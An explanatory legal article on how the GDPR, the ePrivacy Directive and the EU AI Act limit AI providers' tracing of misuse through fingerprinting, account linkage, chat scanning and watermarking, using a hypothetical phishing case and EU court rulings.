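# How privacy law limits the tracing of AI misuse and the provenance of AI outputs

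## How do AI companies trace misuse, and which privacy laws apply?

Tracing misuse of an AI model means identifying the account, and if possible the person or group, responsible for a harmful use. A company may notice suspicious requests to its servers and try to find out who is sending them. Or it may find a fake photograph or fraudulent email already in circulation and try to find out whether its own model produced it, and for whom. Both kinds of tracing rely mostly on records about people, such as what they typed, which device they used and how they paid. In the European Union, two laws limit what a company may do with these records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any handling of data about identifiable people, and the older ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications and of information on users' devices. Together they determine when a company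 may trace misuse, when it must first ask for consent and what data it must later delete.

### Why companies trace

Fraud is a common reason to trace misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to young men in Indonesia, using both manual ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the accounts. It also banned a coordinated network that it placed "very likely" in Cambodia, probably around Poipet, a city that press reports link to scam compounds. It cautioned that people who run such scams can themselves be victims of trafficking and coercion, which matters for anything a company does after a trace.

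Companies also have more urgent reasons to trace misuse. Attackers ask models to write malicious code or look for weaknesses in someone else's network. Some users try to generate sexual images of children, a use of AI that the EU has now prohibited, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. A user may also describe a plan to hurt a particular person, and identifying the account may be the only way to warn anybody.

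Companies also trace misuse to protect their models. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories normally use it on their own models, but it is a form of copying when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each message, to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Even a dispute between businesses over intellectual property can therefore lead an investigator to collect data about named people, and data protection law applies to that data.

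### The phishing case

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot with users in the EU. Its staff notice 40 accounts writing near-identical phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or bank details. Three payment cards pay for all 40 subscriptions. The staff do not yet know whether one person, a gang, or a reseller with unrelated customers runs the accounts, or whether the cards belong to the people using them.

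### What each technique collects

Request fingerprinting recognises a sender from features of their requests. These include the IP address (the network address a request comes from), the time of arrival, the headers in which the sender's software identifies itself, and the structure of the prompt. All of this arrives with the request, so the company does not need to run anything extra on the user's machine. In the phishing case, the 40 accounts might send prompts that differ only in the bank's name, at regular intervals and from the same hosting service.

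Device fingerprinting recognises a device by its characteristics. A script on the company's web page, or code in its app, reads details such as the installed fonts, screen size, time zone, language and browser settings, and sends them to the company. Each value is common, but the combination can be rare enough to recognise the same browser after its owner has deleted all cookies and opened a new account. The ePrivacy Directive is more likely to apply to fingerprinting than to the logging of incoming requests, because fingerprinting collects information from the user's own device.

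Account linkage means inferring from shared signals that several accounts belong to one person or group. The signals are payment cards, phone numbers, IP addresses, device fingerprints and timing. Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The inference can be wrong, since a family may share a card and an office may share an IP address. Anthropic found a single proxy network, a service that resells access to models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing traffic used to copy models with unrelated customers' requests. Treating such a network as one actor will wrongly attribute the copying to some of those customers.

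Behavioural monitoring examines the content of conversations. Programs called classifiers score prompts and outputs for signs of a given kind of misuse, and the company tracks the scores and usage patterns over time. A single message often doesn't reveal misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. To find patterns like this, the company has to keep some record of innocent-looking messages. Behavioural monitoring also exposes more about ordinary users than other tracing techniques do, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

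Output marking and logging start from what the model produces. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that a detector can find. In its simplest form, it shows only that a machine generated the content. A user-level watermark also carries a code for the account, so the company must keep a table that connects codes to accounts. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that states how, when and by what system the file was made. With logging, the company leaves the content unchanged and stores a copy or compact descriptor of each output, usually with a time and an account number. If a victim received one of the phishing emails, the company could use its log to trace the email to one of the 40 accounts even if the email carried no mark.

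Engineers call two unrelated techniques "fingerprinting", and a company can use either without the other. Content fingerprinting computes a compact descriptor of a text or an image, so that a later copy can be matched to the original. Device and request fingerprinting recognise a machine or a sender. Anthropic's "behavioral fingerprinting" is of the second kind, because it looks for the patterns of a distillation attack in incoming traffic.

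### What the three laws protect

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It is not always clear whether a fingerprint or watermark code meets that definition. The law also covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

A company's duties under the GDPR depend on its role. The controller decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the phishing case, the company is the controller because it sells subscriptions to the public and sets its own rules. If a bank instead builds a customer-service assistant on the company's model, the bank decides why its customers' messages go to the model, and the company is the bank's processor. But if the company then decides, for its own purposes, to search those messages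 for misuse, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that search, so it can be both processor and controller for the same message.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The six bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Companies that trace misuse rely mostly on legitimate interests, because phishers, for example, will not consent to an investigation. This basis allows necessary processing without consent unless the person's interests and rights outweigh the purpose.

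A legal basis is not enough by itself. Article 5 sets out principles that apply on top of it, and tracing strains nearly all of them:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: users must be able to learn that the monitoring takes place, though not necessarily the exact signals that would help a fraudster evade it.
- Purpose limitation: a company that collected card details for billing must be able to justify using them to link 40 accounts.
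- Data minimisation: it may use only the data it needs, which is awkward when the misuse shows up only in bulk.
- Accuracy: a false link between two accounts is inaccurate personal data, and the company must correct or erase it.
- Storage limitation: the company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it must secure the data, and a leaked list of suspected criminals would do serious harm to anyone on it by mistake.
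- Accountability: the company must be able to demonstrate all of this, so the burden of proof lies with the company.

Breaches of these principles can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Two protections in the 2002 ePrivacy Directive affect tracing. Under Article 5(3), anyone who stores information on a user's device, or gains access to information already there, needs the user's consent unless a narrow exception applies, even if the information is not personal data. Under Article 5(1), outsiders may not intercept or monitor messages without the consent of the people exchanging them, unless a law authorises it. How far Article 5(1) applies to conversations with a chatbot is debatable. It does apply to ordinary messaging services, so the EU created an exemption to let them look for child sexual abuse material voluntarily. Members of the European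 Parliament voted on 9 July 2026 to narrow that exemption, according to the Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Because the ePrivacy Directive is a directive, each member state writes it into national law, so the wording and the enforcing authority vary by country.

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that under Article 2(7), EU data protection law "applies to personal data processed in connection with" the Act's own rights and obligations. The Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive unaffected except in Articles 4a and 59, which concern bias correction and supervised test environments and do not help a company trace misuse. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market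 before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and newer ones had no grace period, so the duty now covers both. A provider that puts personal data into the mark must still satisfy the GDPR for that data.

### Which authorities carry most weight

Arguments about tracing draw on texts of very different force, and people often quote them as though they were equal.

| Authority | Example | Force |
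|---|---|---|
| Statute | GDPR; AI Act; national laws that implement the ePrivacy Directive | Binds companies; regulators and courts enforce it |
| Court ruling | Judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU | Settles what the statute means for national courts and regulators |
| Regulators' guidance | Guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) | Indicates how regulators will apply the law; does not bind courts |
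| Voluntary code | Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content | Commits only those who sign it |
| Proposal | The data part of the Digital Omnibus | None until adopted |

The EDPB brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its guidelines have more practical weight than their formal rank suggests, because the authorities that agree on them also investigate companies and impose fines. A company may still challenge a guideline in court, and a judgment prevails over it. For example, *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which a code or other stand-in replaces the direct identifiers, are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". That judgment prevails over any guideline that treats such data as always personal.

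The marking rules combine several of these layers. Article 50 is statute, and the European Commission has published guidelines on it. The law firm Cobalt describes the accompanying code, dated 10 June 2026, as voluntary, but a provider that declines to sign it must still mark its content. A company's terms of service are outside this ranking. They can forbid phishing and justify closing an account, but they cannot waive a user's rights under the GDPR.

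### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The proposal in the bottom row of the table could change the rules in the rows above it. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two regulations amending EU digital law. Legislators moved quickly on the AI regulation because they wanted to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

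The other regulation, on data, would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. The Commission proposed that pseudonymised data should not count as personal data for any organisation that lacks the means to re-identify the person. It also wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it also proposed moving the consent rules for cookies into the GDPR, with a longer list of exemptions. Each of these changes could benefit a company that traces misuse. Most obviously, the narrower definition could take some fingerprints and account codes outside the GDPR when the company holding them cannot identify the person behind them.

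The Council, which represents the 27 national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It rejected the new definition. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments kept the existing wording and added standards for pseudonymisation. They would waive consent for access to a device where that access is necessary to provide a service, to measure audiences or to ensure "the security of the user's device". The security exemption may not help the company in the phishing case much, because it would be reading devices to protect other people from the devices' owners. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the Council prefers to keep the ePrivacy rules and add exemptions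 to them.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Two of its committees share the file, and members have presented a first draft report, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. The privacy organisation noyb's *Ranking* analysed over 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone. On 17 November 2026, netzpolitik.org's running file *Digitaler Omnibus* still treated the data part as a proposal. Members are aiming for a vote in February 2027, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiating a final text only after that vote. Until they finish, the company with the 40 accounts has to work under the current GDPR and ePrivacy Directive.

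## When are prompts, fingerprints and watermarks personal data?

The GDPR covers the records of the 40 phishing accounts only if those records are personal data. If tracing data identifies nobody, a company may keep it, combine it with other data and pass it on without a legal basis or a deletion date. The ePrivacy Directive's rule on reading information from users' devices can still apply.

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The EU Court of Justice read "relating to" broadly in *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, so the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data too. By the same reasoning, a fraud score relates to the account holder, even if it is wrong.

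"Identifiable" is harder to interpret. Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, companies should consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the controller or by another person. These means include "singling out" (picking one individual out of a group), and the relevant factors include cost, time and available technology. Much of the dispute is over the words "another person". If they cover anyone anywhere, almost every record is personal data, but if only the holder counts, the same record can be personal data for one company and not for another.

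### Breyer and the logged IP addresses

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the federal government because its websites logged visitors' IP addresses. The government kept the logs to fend off attacks and help prosecute attackers, which is close to what an AI company does when it traces misuse. The addresses were dynamic, meaning an internet provider assigns a new one for each connection. Only the provider's records showed which subscriber had used which address.

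In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a dynamic IP address can also be personal data for the website operator. The address alone does not identify anyone, but the law also covers indirect identification, so one organisation need not hold all the information needed to identify a person. The address is personal data for the operator if it has reasonably likely means of combining the address with the internet provider's records. It has no such means if the law prohibits the identification, or if the effort would be so disproportionate that the risk is insignificant in practice. German law did not let internet providers give subscriber records directly to a website, but it appeared to let a website report an attack to the authorities, who could then obtain the name. The Court considered that route sufficient and left the German courts to confirm that it existed.

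The GDPR therefore still applies to the 40 accounts, even though the names on them are false. The company can report the fraud, and the police can ask the card issuers who holds the three cards.

*Breyer* did not settle how likely the use of such a route must be. A website would report only a tiny fraction of its visitors, yet the Court's reasoning covers the whole log. The reasoning also depends on national law, so an address could be personal data in one country but not in another that offers no comparable route.

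### EDPS v SRB and the coded comments

The second case concerned data that one organisation had coded before sharing them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found a breach.

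The Court's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. It contains three rulings that matter for tracing:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to its author. A prompt in which a user expresses a view is therefore information about that user, whatever its subject.
- Coded data remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key. They may cease to be personal data for a recipient, but only if the safeguards really prevent the recipient from identifying people, including by cross-checking with other sources.
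- The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises at collection, and the collecting organisation's own ability to identify them decides whether it applies. The SRB should have named Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

A sender thus keeps its duties even when the recipient has none. According to the National Law Review, the sender still needs a legal basis for the transfer, but the recipient's inability to identify anyone should count in favour of allowing it, particularly when that basis is legitimate interests.

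The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified the commenters, so the judgment gives no example of sufficient safeguards. It also did not say whether repeatedly recognising the same unnamed person amounts to identifying them. This matters for misuse tracing, because a company often wants to block a returning user and has no interest in their name. Recital 26's reference to singling out supports treating such recognition as identification. The counterargument is that singling out is only a means of identifying someone, so a company that can do no more than that has not identified anyone.

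### Why hashing an ID does not make it anonymous

Many companies hash user IDs before sharing them. A hash function turns an input, such as an email address, into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and no practical calculation can reverse the function. The GDPR treats hashed IDs as pseudonymised rather than anonymous. Under Article 4(5), data is pseudonymised when nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Information is anonymous when nobody can any longer identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

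An attacker can undo a hash by hashing every possible input and looking for a match. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type of IP address, have about 4.3 billion possible values, and a single modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Email addresses are harder to guess, but a company can hash its whole customer list and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops anyone who lacks the key, but its holder can still recompute the hash for any customer. The key is then the "additional information" described in Article 4(5).

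Destroying the key is not always enough either, because each user still has the same code on every record. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of user names. *New York Times* reporters identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot conversations usually contain much more detail than search queries.

The EDPB issued draft guidelines on pseudonymisation for public consultation in January 2025. They treat coded data as personal data if the controller or anyone else could reasonably be expected to combine them with the additional information needed to identify people, even if different organisations hold the data and the information. The draft is useful on techniques such as key management, but it predates *EDPS v SRB*, and the judgment prevails where the two differ on whose means of identification count.

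### The test applied item by item

The table applies these rules to the data used in tracing. The Court has ruled on IP addresses. The other entries apply its reasoning, and a regulator could disagree with some of them.

| Item | For the provider of the model | For an outsider who has only that item |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names someone | Personal data about the person named and about the user | Personal data if the name and context point to one person |
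| IP address | Personal data, through the account or through the authorities | Personal data if the law offers a route to the subscriber |
| Hashed user ID from a business customer | Depends on the safeguards and on what the messages reveal | Usually not, unless the outsider can guess or match the input |
| Request fingerprint | Personal data if stored with an account; probably also if it recognises one sender | Not alone; personal data if the outsider can match it to its own users |
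| Cluster label for linked accounts | Personal data about every individual in the cluster | Meaningless without the list of accounts |
| Watermark that says only "made by this system" | Not personal data | Not personal data |
| User-level watermark | Personal data while the provider can look up the code | Depends on access to the provider's table or to a known author |
| Content fingerprint | Personal data if stored with an account number | Usually not |

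Prompts are clearly personal data in a provider's hands, because even a prompt that names nobody is linked to an account number, an email address and often a payment record. The 40 accounts' prompts mention banks and no individuals, but they are still information about whoever wrote them.

The hashed user ID is the hardest case. Suppose the bank with the customer-service assistant attaches a code to each customer's messages, so that the provider can flag an abuser without learning who it is. The bank can match each code to a customer, so the code is personal data for the bank. The provider could argue that it cannot identify anyone, but that argument fails if a customer types her full name and address into the chat, or if the bank used a plain hash of email addresses and those customers also subscribe to the provider's own service. The argument would be much stronger if the bank used a keyed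 hash, the contract banned re-identification and a filter stripped names from the messages.

The more precise a request fingerprint is, the more useful it is for tracing and the greater the legal risk. A fingerprint shared by thousands of customers who use the same software library describes the library, but one precise enough to recognise a sender across several accounts singles that sender out. The label that the company then puts on the linked accounts is personal data also because of its effect, since staff may close an account based on it.

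A watermark that identifies only the AI system is the same in every user's output, so it cannot distinguish one user from another. A detection result can still become personal data. If a teacher runs a detector on a named student's essay, a finding that a machine wrote it is information about that student.

A user-level watermark carries a code that the provider can match to an account. An outsider learns nothing about the account holder from the code alone. But if the code stays the same across images and the user posts one of them under a real name, anyone who can read the code can attribute the rest to that user. A fraud victim may also be able to reach the provider's account records through the police, as the website operator in *Breyer* could reach the internet provider's records. A content fingerprint carries less risk, because an outsider can use it only to check a copy they already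 have. It leads to a user only if the provider stored an account number with it.

### The dispute over a relative definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would amend Article 4(1) so that whether data are personal for an organisation depends only on whether that organisation could realistically identify the person. A new Article 41a would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data fall outside the definition. The changes would affect more than tracing. According to Mondaq, a company could then use pseudonymised data to train AI, or send them outside the EU without the usual contractual safeguards, as long as the recipient could not identify anyone.

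Supporters say the change only writes down what the Court has already decided. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) described it as "effectively codifying" *EDPS v SRB*. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued that it would also reward companies for pseudonymising data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a February 2026 joint opinion that the new wording went beyond the case law and would narrow the concept of personal data.

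The critics have the stronger argument on one point. Under the Commission's draft recital, passing information to someone who can identify the person makes it personal data "only for those third parties". But in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, and again in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court said that such data also become personal data, indirectly, for the organisation that makes them available. For example, suppose an AI company sent hashed email addresses of suspected fraudsters to a competitor that could match them against its own customers. Sharing the hashes would make them personal data for both companies under the Court's approach, but only for the competitor under the recital.

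National governments' first draft deleted both the new definition and Article 41a from the Commission's text, as Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). France and Poland did too, according to comments that Table.Media published as *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Tar (2026) reported that Germany and Sweden still wanted a relative rule in August, while Portugal wanted no change.

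The compromise was to leave Article 4(1) alone and add an article on pseudonymisation. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, accepts in Article 29a that pseudonymisation can, with suitable safeguards, make a person unidentifiable to everyone except the controller. If the recipient passes the data on and cannot rule out that the next recipient could identify the person, both the transfer and the later use count as processing personal data. The draft does not extend the exception to processors, so the provider behind the bank's assistant would have to treat the hashed IDs as personal data, however strong the hashing, while answering customers on the bank's behalf.

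The article also changed who would decide what counts as effective pseudonymisation. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objected that a May draft gave the task to the EDPB, which would in effect define the limits of its own jurisdiction. The law firm Noerr criticised the Council for abandoning the change to Article 4(1), which the firm considered the right approach.

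The text that the governments agreed on 21 October, document 14756/26, most likely keeps the current definition of personal data in Article 4(1) and puts a relative rule for pseudonymised data beside it. Accounts of the text appear to conflict, but they fit this structure. White and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) report that the Council kept the current definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a "relative definition" supported by an article on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* calls the definition only ostensibly unchanged, which also fits. The compromise of 3 September had the same structure, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

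For tracing, such a rule would be narrower than the Commission's. It would help a company that receives hashed user IDs and cannot reverse them. It would probably not help with a request fingerprint, which a company builds from raw traffic without replacing anyone's identifier. Whoever holds the fingerprint would still have to apply the Court's test of whether it can be traced to a person.

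## Can a provider scan conversations for misuse without consent?

A provider's copy of a prompt is personal data, so the provider needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to run any program that scans prompts for phishing. Consent is nearly useless here. Legitimate interests can support scanning if the provider looks for defined kinds of misuse and limits what its staff read. But that basis is not enough for everything in prompts, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their politics and sometimes their crimes, and the GDPR has stricter rules for such information.

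### Why consent fits badly

Valid consent is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person can withdraw it at any time. The people behind the 40 phishing accounts would refuse consent. If they had consented when they signed up, they could withdraw after the first warning, just when the company had a reason to look more closely.

The company could make consent a condition of using the chatbot, but such consent would probably be invalid. Under Article 7(4), consent is less likely to be valid when a company requires it for processing that the service does not need. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Facebook's users must be able to refuse such processing without giving up the service altogether. The operator must offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. A phishing gang could therefore pay for an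 unscanned chatbot and avoid detection.

A user's consent also covers only that user. The phishers' prompts may contain the names and email addresses of their targets, and other users write about their spouses, colleagues and patients. The company has no practical way to ask any of these people for consent.

A provider that asks for consent as a courtesy and then scans the chats of people who refused has misled them about their choice. Changing the legal basis later is also difficult. McIntyre (2025), in *One-stop-shop Case Digest*, reviewed 62 cross-border decisions for the EDPB and found that regulators mostly refused to let a company switch to legitimate interests after its first legal basis had failed. Estonia's authority made an exception for a ride-hailing company that had wrongly relied on contract to justify drivers' ratings of passengers. The company's old terms had at least mentioned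 legitimate interests in safety, and it later wrote a proper assessment and notified passengers. A provider should therefore choose its legal basis before the first scan and name it in the privacy notice.

Consent still suits cases where users have a real choice, such as whether to volunteer their chats to help train a better phishing detector. The ePrivacy Directive separately requires consent for reading information from a user's device.

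### The case that tested every legal basis

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* concerned Meta's practice of collecting data about Facebook users' activity on its other services and on third-party websites and apps, and linking that data to their Facebook accounts. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that the users had not validly consented. A German court then asked the CJEU whether another legal basis could justify the practice. The CJEU considered each of the other bases and left their final application to the German court.

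For processing based on a contract, the Court asked whether it was "objectively indispensable" to the main subject of the agreement. Processing does not pass this test just because it is useful or mentioned in the terms. Personalised content appeared to fail because Meta could offer a social network without it. Misuse scanning fails for a similar reason, since a chatbot can explain a tax form without anyone checking the conversation for phishing. The EDPB had already taken this view of fraud monitoring in its 2019 guidelines on online contracts. A provider could argue that a filter that blocks dangerous answers is part of the product. This is plausible for filtering a single answer, but it does not justify comparing thousands of prompts across accounts.

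The Court also held that a commercial operator cannot invoke vital interests, the basis for protecting someone's life, "absolutely and in a purely abstract and preventive manner". That basis may cover a provider's response when it finds a user planning an imminent attack on a named person, but not the routine scanning that uncovered the plan. The Court thought a company like Meta was unlikely to have been entrusted with a public task.

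A legal obligation can justify processing if the law imposing it is proportionate and serves a public interest, and if the company needs the data to comply. The Court told the German judges to check whether any law obliged Meta to collect and store data in case an authority asked for it. AI providers face a similar question under the AI Act.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must meet all three conditions of a test. It must pursue a legitimate interest and tell users what it is, the processing must be strictly necessary for that interest, and users' interests and rights must not override it. Personalised advertising failed this test because users of a free network could not reasonably expect the company to use their data this way without their consent. The Court added that monitoring so much of people's online activity could make them feel continuously watched. It also doubted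 that product improvement could outweigh users' interests when data is processed on this scale.

The Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest, but told the German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to keep Facebook secure. The same question would apply to an AI provider that also runs an email service or a search engine. Checking the chatbot's own logs for phishing is much easier to defend than combining those logs with the user's emails and search history.

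In *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, Barczentewicz cautions against reading the judgment too broadly, because it dealt with data from outside the platform, not data that Facebook collected directly. This distinction favors a provider that scans only conversations with its own chatbot. But a conversation about a failing marriage can be more intimate than a list of visited websites, so the Court's concern about continuous monitoring may still apply.

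The Court was strictest about helping the police, holding that a private operator like Meta cannot, in principle, have a legitimate interest in sharing information with law-enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crimes, because this is unrelated to its commercial activity. In 2025 the Swedish data protection authority applied this ruling to Flightradar, a flight-tracking site, and appears to have given no weight to the site's argument that police used its data. An AI company therefore cannot justify scanning chats by saying that this helps the police catch phishers. It needs a reason of its own, although it may still be able to report crimes it comes across.

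### Whose interest does the scanning serve?

The GDPR's preamble gives two relevant examples of legitimate interests: processing strictly necessary to prevent fraud (Recital 47) and processing for network and information security (Recital 49). Recital 49 does not fit the 40 accounts well, because their emails attack people outside the company and do not threaten its network. It would fit better if the phishers had broken into other customers' accounts.

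The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft on legitimate interests. In it, the board accepts that a service provider may have a legitimate interest in preventing customers from misusing its service, and that other customers and third parties may have one in having fraud detected. This covers both the company and the bank that the phishers impersonate. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) also accepted detecting fraudulent content or behaviour as a possible legitimate interest in developing AI. However, the opinion's example concerns building a detector, and running one on live conversations needs its own assessment.

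A legitimate interest must be lawful, precise and real. In its guidelines, the EDPB gives the example of a neighbourhood group that wants cameras "for the greater good of society" but names no safety problem, and considers this too vague to assess. A provider's aim of scanning "to keep AI safe" is too vague for the same reason. The EDPB also rejects "combating fraud" as a description in a privacy policy. "Detecting accounts that use our chatbot to impersonate banks" would be precise enough without revealing the signals the company looks for.

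The interest must also belong to the company or to specific third parties. The Worldcoin Foundation, which verifies identities with iris scans, cited the privacy of internet users in general as its interest. Bavaria's data protection authority replied that a private operator cannot assert a public interest, but accepted that a public interest may add weight where it overlaps with the operator's own. This matters most for the gravest misuse, such as a plan to spread a pathogen, which threatens the public at large rather than specific people. A provider that scans for such plans should therefore rely on its own interest in not supplying the means to carry them out.

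The CJEU also accepted, in a 2024 case about a tennis federation's sale of members' data, that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, so a provider may scan for competitors who copy its model. According to McIntyre, a Spanish decision gave commercial interests less weight in the balancing test that follows. Scanning every customer's chats would be harder to justify to protect a product than to protect fraud victims.

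### Is it necessary to scan every chat?

Scanning can be useful without being necessary. If the company could reasonably protect its interest just as effectively by less intrusive means, it must use those means.

In the phishing case, the shared payment cards might have led the company to the group without anyone reading a message. But billing data cannot show what the accounts are doing, and checking it would not catch a phisher who pays for one account with one card. Waiting for complaints would not work as well, because victims rarely know which model wrote the email that fooled them. The company should test these alternatives and keep the results, because it has to prove that scanning everything catches phishing that the alternatives miss.

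Regulators have given companies considerable latitude on fraud, as the decisions in McIntyre's digest show:

- Sweden's authority let an online shop send customers' names, contact details and IP addresses to an outside fraud-checking firm, because the shop lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.
- Swedish and Romanian decisions let a music service and a photo library keep identifiers of people who had used a free trial, to stop them from taking another. The companies kept the card details and email addresses only in cryptographically altered form.
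- A German authority let an auction site probe every visitor's computer for signs of remote control, even though it found that ordinary visitors would not expect this.

Regulators have found other measures unnecessary. Spain's authority decided that a hotel did not need guests' photographs to prevent fraud when staff could check names and room numbers. Berlin's authority decided that a company did not need customers' telephone numbers to ask about suspicious orders, because it could block the orders instead.

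The Worldcoin decision is the strongest precedent against universal scanning. The foundation wanted to keep the iris codes of everyone who closed an account, so banned users could not return under a new identity. The Bavarian authority accepted the aim but objected that this placed every user under "general suspicion". Worldcoin could instead have asked the connected services whether a particular user was blocked.

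A provider can argue that its case differs from Worldcoin's. There is no advance list of the chats that contain phishing, and the provider can discard a negative result within seconds, whereas Worldcoin would have kept biometric data about innocent people. The objection becomes much stronger if the provider stores everybody's chats to search later for misuse it has not yet thought of. The EDPB also warns that security tools that inspect the content of communications on a large scale may weigh heavily in the balancing.

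### Software that reads everything and staff who read a little

In the balancing test, the company compares the harm it prevents with the effect on everyone it monitors. Relevant factors include the sensitivity and amount of the data, the users' reasonable expectations and the consequences of a mistake. Continuous monitoring can also deter people from asking lawful questions, such as ones about a medical condition or a banned book.

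Automatic scanning affects every user, but only slightly if the program produces only a phishing score. Human review affects far fewer people, but a stranger reads what they wrote. The number of people whose chats are reviewed depends on the classifier's error rate. Suppose the service handles 10 million chats a day and 100 of them contain phishing. A classifier that catches 90% of the phishing and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other chats will flag 90 phishing chats and about 10,000 innocent ones. If staff open all the flagged chats, fewer than one in a hundred will contain phishing. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.001%, the classifier will flag about 100 innocent chats along with the 90 phishing chats.

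A review programme that would be disproportionate with the first classifier could therefore be acceptable with the second. The company can also reduce false alarms without a better classifier by waiting for another signal before anyone reads a chat. In the phishing case, several accounts sent nearly identical emails, which is a good reason to open those accounts' chats but not anyone else's.

Most people who use a chatbot would probably not be surprised that software checks for abuse, but fewer would expect an employee to read their messages about a divorce. A privacy notice helps, but the EDPB says that notice alone does not make processing expected, and neither does the fact that competitors do the same. In the Swedish shop's case, the authority treated an incomplete notice as a minor deficiency, because customers buying on credit could expect a fraud check. The Czech authority found that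 users of an antivirus program could not have expected the company to share the browsing histories of about 100 million of them with another company in its group, because they had installed the software to protect their privacy. The same reasoning could apply to a provider that advertises its chatbot as a private confidant.

Hiding the consequences from users also counts against a company. In a Lithuanian case, an online marketplace hid some users' posts from others without telling the users who wrote them. The authority accepted that blocking abusive users served the platform's security, but found that doing so secretly was neither necessary nor proportionate.

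Safeguards can weigh in a provider's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so basic security and the deletion of unneeded data do not count. The Estonian ride-hailing company let passengers challenge their ratings, limited which employees could see them and required manual review of automated suspensions, and the authority then accepted the system. An AI provider could similarly show reviewers only the flagged passage, hide the account holder's name until they confirm misuse, and record each time somebody opens a chat.

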